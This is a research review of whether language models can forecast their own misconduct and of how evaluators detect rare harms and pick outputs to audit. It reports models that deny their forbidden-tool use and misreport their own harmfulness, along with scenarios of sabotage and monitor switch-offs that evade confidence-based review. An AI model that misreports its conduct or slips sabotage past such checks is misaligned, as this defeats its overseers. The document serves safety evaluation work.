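*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is probably the most thorough test of self-prediction so far. Five of its nine evaluations measured demographic bias, sycophancy, reward hacking, lying under pressure (with scenarios from MASK) and the use of forbidden tools under mounting pressure (with the PropensityBench benchmark). Two put the model in charge of airline bookings and measured how often it broke the airline's rules or passed the customer to a human. Another covered blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die. The ninth, accuracy on exam questions, has no moral content and served as a comparison.

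There were twelve model entries: six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is an exam subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a right answer in that subject when the user insists on another. The researchers predicted these rates in fifteen ways and calculated, for each model, the correlation across conditions between the predicted rates $\hat y_i$ and the measured rates $y_i$. A prediction that was the same for every condition scored zero. Like AUROC, this mostly rewards getting the order right. They measured errors in the overall level separately, as

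$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}(\hat y_i-y_i)$$

where $C$ is the number of conditions.

Measured rates come from a limited number of runs, so even a perfect forecast would not correlate perfectly with them. The researchers estimated the best attainable correlation, or noise ceiling, for each combination of model and evaluation. They dropped combinations where more than half of the variation in measured rates was sampling noise.

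They also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, the share of real variation specific to the model is

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9, for example, the share is 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. A failure of self-prediction therefore means little for exam accuracy and much more for rule-breaking.

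The table gives the average correlations for seven of the methods. The last column covers all nine evaluations, except that the row for the model's own record leaves out the blackmail evaluation.

| Basis of the prediction | Exam accuracy | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | MASK | PropensityBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
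| Model asked about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Model shown its own record on other conditions | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact items | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
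| Other models' forecasts about themselves, shown the exact items | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Asking a model how often it would do something, given only a description of the situation, is almost useless for finding out where it behaves worst. Showing it the exact items helps. The best predictor never consults the model at all, although it requires running the same tests on other models. (Forecasts made from outside the model are a separate subject, taken up in the next section.)

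Models forecast their own correctness better than their own conduct. When they saw the exact items, their forecasts about themselves correlated at 0.43 with their exam accuracy but at only 0.06 with their use of forbidden tools. When the same question was about AI agents in general, the correlation on PropensityBench was 0.43, so the models had relevant knowledge but didn't use it when the question was about "you".

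Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether entries with higher exam accuracy were better at forecasting their own behavior. The correlation was 0.48 when models saw only descriptions, which could be chance with twelve entries (p ≈ 0.12), and 0.04 when they saw the items. This is only weak evidence about calibration, which exam accuracy does not measure, but it gives little support to the idea that factually reliable models forecast their own behavior better.

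### What each control rules out

Measurement noise can lower a correlation even when a model has self-knowledge, but it was not the main reason for the low correlations here. Even when models could see the exact items, the typical forecast achieved only 27% of the noise ceiling, the highest correlation possible given the noise. The forecasts were also consistent. When the researchers split repeated forecasts into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.8 to 0.95.

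The models might have imagined different situations from those tested. Showing them the exact items rules this out for the five evaluations that don't involve long tasks or staged scenarios. In the others, the models saw only the opening state, so a poor forecast may partly reflect how hard it is to foresee a long interaction.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether the models could predict their own behaviour but misreported it when asked directly. They used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many it would engage in, not which ones. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimated rate for that behaviour. For the six smaller models on four evaluations, the correlation between these estimates and actual behaviour was 0.00. The technique therefore revealed no hidden self-knowledge,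 though the researchers say they can't fully exclude strategic misreporting.

The correlation of 0.24 when models saw the exact items does not appear to reflect self-knowledge. Replacing "you" with "capable AI agents in general" did not make the forecasts worse, as it should have if models were drawing on knowledge of themselves. Each model's forecasts also correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Models forecast about equally well from their own track records and from another model's.

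After the researchers controlled for other models' behaviour, forecasts made from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the models' own behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Some of this may be self-knowledge, but it could also come from the models noticing details in the items that the average behaviour of other models doesn't reflect.

The researchers wrote down thirteen predictions before scoring the held-out data. Nine held, one partly held and three failed. One of the failures strengthens the negative result. In the development data, models had seemed to have an advantage in predicting their own PropensityBench results and exam accuracy, but that advantage disappeared in the held-out data. None of the controls deals with evaluation awareness.

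Training can improve self-prediction, but narrowly. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its next response to a given prompt, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Its forecasts of how it behaves across situations barely improved, with their correlation with its actual behaviour rising from 0.18 to 0.19. They tentatively suggest that a model is already computing its next response when it predicts it, whereas no single computation contains how often it does something across many situations.

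Training a model to predict its own behaviour better doesn't prove that it has privileged access to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about each other's. After training on the other's data, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

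### Denials from harmless and harmful models

Naming the model as the subject of the question consistently made the forecast more flattering. When models had only descriptions to go on, their forecasts about themselves were 19 percentage points too low on average, and 42 points too low on PropensityBench.

On PropensityBench, every model answered that it would essentially never use the forbidden tools. This was true in the tests for three of the twelve entries (both versions of GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning). The other nine used the tools about 42% of the time on average. Since harmless and harmful models gave the same answer, its likelihood ratio was 1, and an evaluator should not have changed their estimate of a model's propensity to use the tools because of it.

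Describing the misconduct more fully lowered models' forecasts that they would commit it. For reward hacking, a Gemini model's average forecast fell from 75% to 0% when the question described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points.

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only descriptions of the evaluations gave forecasts 15 points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore recommend the general question when evaluators have to rely on asking the model. It is less likely to give false reassurance, but it isn't more precise. When models saw the exact items, the average error was 24 points for the general question and 23 for the question about "you". The general question's errors went in both directions and partly cancelled.

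Adding a fixed correction to a model's denial wouldn't work well, because the bias depends on the evaluation and on what the model sees. For example, models shown the exact MASK items overestimated their own lying by 15 points.

### Models that describe themselves as harmful

A study from earlier in 2026, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff), seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers made three sizes of GPT-4.1 broadly harmful by fine-tuning them on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. This gave them 15 models, including the three originals.

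The researchers measured harmfulness by giving each model 320 provocative prompts, such as a request for a way to make money by scamming, and scoring the worst of ten responses to each. To learn the model's stated intentions, they asked what it would prefer in hypothetical situations. They also had it rate itself as harmful or harmless in four ways. In one of these, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, one standing for "harmful" and the other for "harmless".

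Across the 15 models, harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with stated intentions and 0.79 with self-ratings. Intentions and self-ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but both are things the models said, so this correlation doesn't show that either matches behavior.

The averages are more informative than the correlations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness and 0 for harmful intentions.

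| Models | Harmfulness | Stated harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The models' self-ratings rose and fell with their harmfulness. But while the models trained on insecure code scored 0.39 for harmfulness and rated themselves 0.36, the retrained trivia models were about as harmful, at 0.43, and rated themselves only 0.14. Someone who relied on self-ratings to check whether retraining had worked would have wrongly concluded that it had nearly eliminated the trivia models' harmful behaviour.

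The success looks more fragile in a follow-up, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, by Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. In the table, a response counts as harmful if at least one of ten attempts was harmful.

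| Training data | Harmful responses | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical and sports advice (three models) | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The last three models also tended to reject their most harmful responses when asked to predict what they would say. In a task like the one in *Confidently Deceptive*, the researchers showed each model its own response next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The insecure-code model picked its own response 97% of the time when that response was fairly harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful.

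These models still rated themselves as somewhat misaligned, scoring 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale where the original Qwen scored 0.04. A developer who compared ratings from before and after fine-tuning would therefore have had a warning that the choice between the two descriptions did not give. A rise in self-rated harm is worth investigating, but a model's failure to describe itself as harmful is very little evidence that it is safe, since the models trained on security and legal advice were among the most harmful of the six.

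### Why the results differ

Vaugrante and colleagues compared models with one another, while Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within each model. If three models misbehaved in 5%, 40% and 80% of situations on average, and each gave its own average as the forecast for every situation, the forecasts would distinguish the models perfectly. They would still score zero in *Strangers to Themselves* because they wouldn't show which situations each model behaves worst in.

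Differences installed by training are also unusually large, and large differences are easier to detect through noise. Suppose a model's self-rating is $b$ times its true harmfulness plus random noise with standard deviation $e$. If harmfulness has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across models, the correlation between the two is

$$r=\frac{b\sigma}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma^2+e^2}}$$

If we treat the 0.79 as an ordinary correlation, the same self-ratings would correlate with harmfulness at only 0.31 among models that differed a quarter as much, and at 0.13 among models that differed a tenth as much. A self-rating could therefore be good for detecting a model that someone has badly damaged but nearly useless for choosing between two ordinary releases.

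The study of GPT-4.1 also lacks the control that did most of the work in *Strangers to Themselves*. Nobody asked the harmful models about AI systems in general. If training on wrong trivia had made them describe all AI as harmful, their self-ratings would have risen in the same way. They may also have been playing a malicious character, which would both give harmful advice and call itself harmful. Weckauff and colleagues point out that such a model needs no access to its internal states. (An evaluator might not mind why the self-rating was right, but would want to know when it will fail, and their three disowning models are cases where this character was only half in place.)

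The effect sometimes persists against a suitable baseline. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose things such as apartments and holidays according to randomly assigned preferences. The models then reported how much weight they gave each attribute, and these reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. For untrained models asked the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models couldn't have relied on common sense alone. They may have learned a fact about themselves in training instead of observing how they choose, but their reports were specific to them.

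### Ordinary differences between models

Comparing ordinary models, without introducing differences between them, helps separate the explanations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared 25 models from 17 developers. Each model rated itself 30 times on each of 300 items about behavior typical of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The answers fell into five traits. Then 151 people rated the models' responses to everyday prompts on the same traits.

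The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. So comparing models instead of situations isn't enough to make self-reports informative. The success with GPT-4.1 is probably explained more by the size of the installed differences, or by the fact that training installed them.

Unreliable human ratings weren't the main problem either. Of the five traits, people agreed most about how guarded each model was, meaning how readily it refused ambiguous requests, yet their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Only verbosity had a sizeable correlation, at 0.40, and even then its interval included zero. None of the five traits is a harmful propensity, but guardedness is fairly close to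 what safety tests measure.

The models' self-descriptions were very consistent across runs, with a correlation of at least 0.965, so consistency is not evidence that a self-description is true.

Contreras also found that self-reports can look more accurate when AI judges, rather than people, check them. Self-reports of responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with them, correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), but it is a reason for some caution about the GPT-4.1 study, in which GPT-4.1 itself judged how harmful the responses were.

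*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google, 2026) found a similar gap in the advice models give. The researchers turned statements from psychological questionnaires into about 2,300 dilemmas. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking it, but all ten people consulted preferred to wait.

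On dilemmas that divided people, most of the 25 models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time, although all of them rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. This does not by itself show that the self-ratings were wrong, because a model could sincerely favour thinking before acting and still choose the quick option in many of these dilemmas. Stronger evidence against the self-reports is that they often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive, empathetic or assertive than others. Even within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with less of the matching behaviour.

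### The gap between claimed and actual altruism

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* proposes that evaluators routinely report a "calibration gap" as a measure of alignment:

$$\text{gap}=\text{self-reported altruism}-\text{measured altruism}$$

By its thresholds, a model is well calibrated if its self-reported altruism is within 5 percentage points of its rate of altruistic choices, and severely miscalibrated if the gap exceeds 15 points. Across the 24 models, self-reported altruism averaged 77.5% and altruistic choices averaged 65.6%, a gap of about 12 points. The correlation between the two measures across models was 0.36, which could be due to chance.

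One problem is that the gap is calculated partly from measured altruism, so a model that behaves less altruistically gets a larger gap unless its self-reported altruism falls too. Given the spreads reported for the 24 models, the gap would correlate with measured altruism at about −0.64 even if self-reports were unrelated to behavior. A correlation between this kind of miscalibration and bad conduct therefore results partly from how the gap is calculated, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that self-knowledge makes models behave better.

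The measure also needs a generic baseline. Five of the 24 models fall within 5 points of zero, but ten would have done so if every model had reported the group's average behavior, 65.6%, as its own. Most of those ten would have looked self-aware even though their reports contained nothing specific to them.

The paper supports the measure partly by claiming that well-calibrated models behave more consistently across scenarios. It compares the "three best-calibrated models", Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, with poorly calibrated ones. But in the paper's results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has only the fifth-smallest calibration gap. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B have smaller gaps but are left out of the comparison. The three chosen models are also more altruistic, with rates of 71% to 85%, compared with 64% and 60% for the two omitted models. High altruism might explain their consistency, since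 a model that nearly always makes the altruistic choice has little room to vary.

The reported standard deviation of 0.14 is also surprisingly low. Each model answered each of the 17 scenarios three times. If a model had the same 71% chance of an altruistic choice every time, luck alone would give its scenario rates a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71\times 0.29}{3}}\approx 0.26$$

and real differences between scenarios would normally add to that. The published figure may come from some coarser grouping of the scenarios. A fair test would use all 24 models, compare those with similar levels of altruism, and run each scenario many more times.

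## Predicting failures and deciding what to check

Other models' test results predicted a model's conduct better than its own forecasts did. Even if evaluators stop asking models about themselves, calibration on facts can help with oversight, because a supervisor can use a model's confidence to decide which outputs to check. This helps mainly when the failures are honest mistakes. Calibration on facts has little to do with whether a model behaves the same way each time it meets the same situation, or with how well an outsider can forecast how often it will cause harm.

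### Consistent and erratic failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail in the same way each time or differently on each attempt. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the intended one. Variance is how widely single runs scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error incoherence":

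$$\text{error incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The sums run over the questions. A value of 0 means the model repeats each failure exactly, and a value of 1 means its failures have no consistent direction.

Two hypothetical models each face ten scenarios in which they could switch off a monitor. A run scores 1 if the model switches the monitor off and 0 if it doesn't, and the intended score is 0. If a model switches the monitor off in a share $r$ of its runs on a scenario, its error on that scenario is $r$, with $r^2$ from bias and $r(1-r)$ from variance.

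Model X always switches off the monitor in one scenario and never in the other nine. Its total error is 1, all of it bias, so its error incoherence is 0. Model Y switches off the monitor in 10% of its runs in all ten scenarios. Its total error is also 1, but 0.9 of that is variance.

Both models misbehave in 10% of their runs, so X's perfect consistency doesn't make it safer. An evaluator who ran each of the ten scenarios once would certainly catch X and would have a 65% chance of catching Y. But if the evaluator left out the one scenario in which X misbehaves, X would pass however many times the other nine were run, while running each of those nine once would still give a 61% chance of catching Y.

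Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered exam questions, repaired software and answered questions about AI risk, such as whether they would accept being shut down. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Errors were more incoherent in runs longer than the model's median for that question, although accuracy was about the same.

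Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for minimizing a function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to optimize it reliably.

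Averaging several answers reduced variance and left bias unchanged, but it cannot undo an irreversible action, such as an agent deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics attacked both the conclusion and the word "incoherence". By this measure, a model that almost never fails is highly incoherent if its failures vary, and a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. Critics also pointed out that in most of the experiments, the consistency of errors increased or stayed the same as models grew. Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post to say that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur, and that its relationship with model intelligence is "inconsistent".

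Another criticism was that the main result is trivial, because harder tasks cause more slips, so slips will make up a growing share of errors unless deliberate misconduct grows as fast. The comparison of longer and shorter runs on the same question partly addresses this, because the task was equally hard for both groups.

The most serious objection for an evaluator of propensities is that a model can be biased, giving the same wrong answer every time, either because it can't do better or because it tends to choose that answer. Most of the tasks had a known right answer and the model had nothing to gain by getting them wrong, so the bias on them probably reflects a lack of ability. One of the researchers replied that deceptive scheming would also register as bias, since a schemer would consistently reach an outcome that nobody intended. That is right if the model schemes during the test, but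 a model that behaves well throughout the test and badly afterwards would show neither bias nor variance. The researchers also say that bias could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, but they believe this did not happen to any meaningful extent in their tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence about sabotage and reward hacking.

### Variance and stated uncertainty

A model can give the same probabilities in every run even when those probabilities express uncertainty. In the multiple-choice tests, the frontier models gave a probability for each option, and Hägele and colleagues measured how these probabilities changed between runs. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to its preferred answer on every question and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but if its probabilities are the same in every run, all of its error counts as bias.

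Suppose another model assigns the right answer a probability of 95% in six runs out of ten and 5% in the other four. Its mean squared error is 0.36, of which 0.19 is variance, so its error incoherence is about 54%. By this measure, only the calibrated model's failures are purely systematic.

Real models also repeat their mistakes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 100 trivia questions and drew three more answers to each. All three new answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among the samples. Matta and colleagues found that agreement did much better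 than stated confidence in a Qwen model. Meyer and Rossi's figures are rough because each model made fewer than ten errors, but they are enough to show that agreement and stated confidence measure different things.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An evaluator can forecast how often a model will cause harm even if the model is erratic and badly calibrated. The difficulty is that a test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss a behaviour that only one prompt in 100,000 triggers.

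Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. A prompt that has never produced a harmful reply may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one. In a large deployment, much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

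Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the curve to larger $n$.

This invented example uses two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest has $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in $n$ therefore divides the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 replies, compared with once in 10,000 for the riskiest prompt in the test.

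The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast how often the prompts would lead the model to prefer a misaligned option in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the prompts' scores instead of concentrating on the highest.

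| Forecast | Extrapolation from the top ten | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

A minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For dangerous substances, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the method underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

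Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had yet made the model favour the misaligned option.

These forecasts don't need a calibrated model. When software draws replies according to the model's probabilities, a reply with a probability of 0.001 appears about once in 1,000 runs. The probability describes how often the model gives that reply, whether or not the reply is true. Evaluators need to check it against an answer key only when they use it as a measure of confidence in a factual claim.

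These forecasts don't directly measure real harm. For most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and searched them for key terms, the method was right 75% of the time about when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The test prompts and the simulated deployment also came from the same source, and the deployment was never more than 1,000 times larger than the test. Real users may ask different things, and a model that recognizes test prompts may answer them differently.

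### Estimating rare outputs with an unsafe copy

Measuring a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour is on prompts like those in real use, becomes imprecise once the behaviour is rare enough. If a model gives a harmful reply to some request once in 10,000 tries, 500 tries will most likely produce none.

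Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get around this by sampling from an altered copy of the model. They add a pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful replies more common, a technique called activation steering. Then they correct for the alteration by weighting each reply $x_i$ by the ratio of its probability under the original model, $p$, to its probability under the altered copy, $q$:

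$$\hat r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge model rates the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose 250 of 500 replies from the altered copy are harmful, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is (250/500) × (1/5,000), or one in 10,000. Real replies have unequal weights, so the researchers also search for an alteration that keeps the estimate stable.

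The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, in tests of two models with 20 leading questions for each behavior.

Angell and colleagues show why single replies are a poor guide. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely reply, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them in 10,000 tries. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

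Small changes in wording greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore of little use to an evaluator without estimates for many others.

With many estimates, the calculation for a deployment is simple. If a share $s$ of requests has a risk above some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ requests does is

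$$1-(1-s)^n$$

With $s$ at 0.1% and 1,000 requests, that is 63%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions fitted well. But they divided the rewordings at random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests, which would have made prediction easier than it would be in a real deployment. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and they haven't yet tried it on reasoning models or long conversations.

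### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Confidence could help with oversight if models already act on it, for instance by declining questions they would probably get wrong. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this with 1,000 difficult four-option questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They first recorded each model's confidence when it had to answer, then gave it a fifth option to abstain.

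GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its earlier confidence, based on token probabilities that the researchers had recalibrated, predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. Ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

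To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed confidence down hardest and on 7.0% when they pushed it up hardest. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

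A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is partly circular. The researchers defined high confidence by how much more probable the model's best answer was than abstaining, and they counted a fall in the probability of abstaining as part of the shift in confidence. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so this measure is almost the same as the decision itself.

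The better evidence is that, for all four models in the main analysis, confidence recorded before the models could abstain predicted what they did later. Stated confidence also added to the prediction for each model, even though it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the recalibrated token probabilities did.

Models therefore use something like confidence to control at least one kind of behaviour. But they abstained to avoid being wrong, and a model that was sure its sabotage would work would have no such reason to hold back.

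When the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, GPT-4o was still far too cautious. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. A supervisor can't assume that a model will apply a threshold as instructed, even when its confidence is informative.

### Spending 100 checks on 1,000 outputs

Supervisors can also select outputs to check themselves, by choosing those with the lowest confidence. Suppose that a model makes 1,000 code changes, and a reviewer has time to check 100. The model states its confidence that each change works, giving 95% for 900 of them and 50% for the other 100. If it is perfectly calibrated, an average of 45 of the confident changes and 50 of the doubtful ones will be faulty.

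Suppose that ten of the confident changes do what the user asked but also switch off a security log. The code still works, as it did in the earlier bug-repair example with the stolen passwords, so calibration doesn't require the model to assign these changes lower confidence.

| Checks | Honest errors caught, of 95 | Harmful changes caught, of 10 | Chance of catching any harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
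| 100 least confident | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 at random | 9.5 | 1 | 65% |
| 50 least confident, 50 at random from the rest | about 29 | about 0.5 | 42% |

Checking the least confident changes is clearly the best way to catch honest errors, but it misses every harmful change. Mixing the two kinds of check catches fewer errors but gives a fair chance of finding a harmful change. The averages understate the value of that chance, because any sensible reviewer who found one hidden act of sabotage would go back over the other 999 changes, while finding an honest error fixes only that error.

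Random checks are also informative when they find nothing. If a reviewer checks 100 of 1,000 changes at random and all are harmless, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of the 1,000 are harmful. Finding no harm in the 100 changes the model was least confident about would establish nothing definite about the other 900.

The result would be different if the harmful outputs were false statements that the model rated as probably false, as Qwen often did when asked about its own deceptive answers. A reviewer who started with the lowest-rated outputs would then find many of the harmful ones early.

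Calibration helps the reviewer decide how much to check. If the model's confidence is calibrated, the reviewer can expect about 45 errors among the 900 unchecked changes. If the model had stated 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 50%, it would have been badly calibrated, but the same 100 changes would still have had the lowest confidence, so checking them would have caught the same 50 errors.

The ranking is noisier than this in practice. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence but kept each answer fixed, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers. They recommend using confidence to trigger outside checks, not as evidence of truth. Confidence would help a supervisor even less on long tasks, where agents' early confidence predicts the outcome poorly. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, adds that a threshold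 chosen with knowledge of the actual errors gives a lower bound on the amount of review, and that no real reviewer can reach this bound.

A good checking scheme can use a model's confidence without relying on it to be accurate. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses confidence to choose which labels people should verify, with guarantees on the error rate that hold even if the confidence is miscalibrated. Recalibrating the confidence still somewhat reduced the number of checks needed in its labelling tests. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) simulates audits that group a model's outputs by confidence and draw random samples to estimate its overall accuracy. Sampling from every group helps an evaluator worried about sabotage, because some confident outputs will be checked. Both methods still depend on reviewers checking for harm, since a reviewer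 who only tests whether the code works will approve all ten harmful changes.

### The calibration of the judge

Evaluators usually have another model classify outputs as harmful or harmless. This judge's confidence that its verdict is right is separate from the tested model's confidence that its answer is right. A report that an evaluation used "calibrated confidence" could mean either.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested judges of this kind on seven safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. Each model had to flag an item or let it pass. Among the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, OLMo 2 7B was the best calibrated (ECE 0.127), but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama 3.1 8B was the worst calibrated (ECE 0.368) and missed only 8%, but it flagged 85% of the harmless items.

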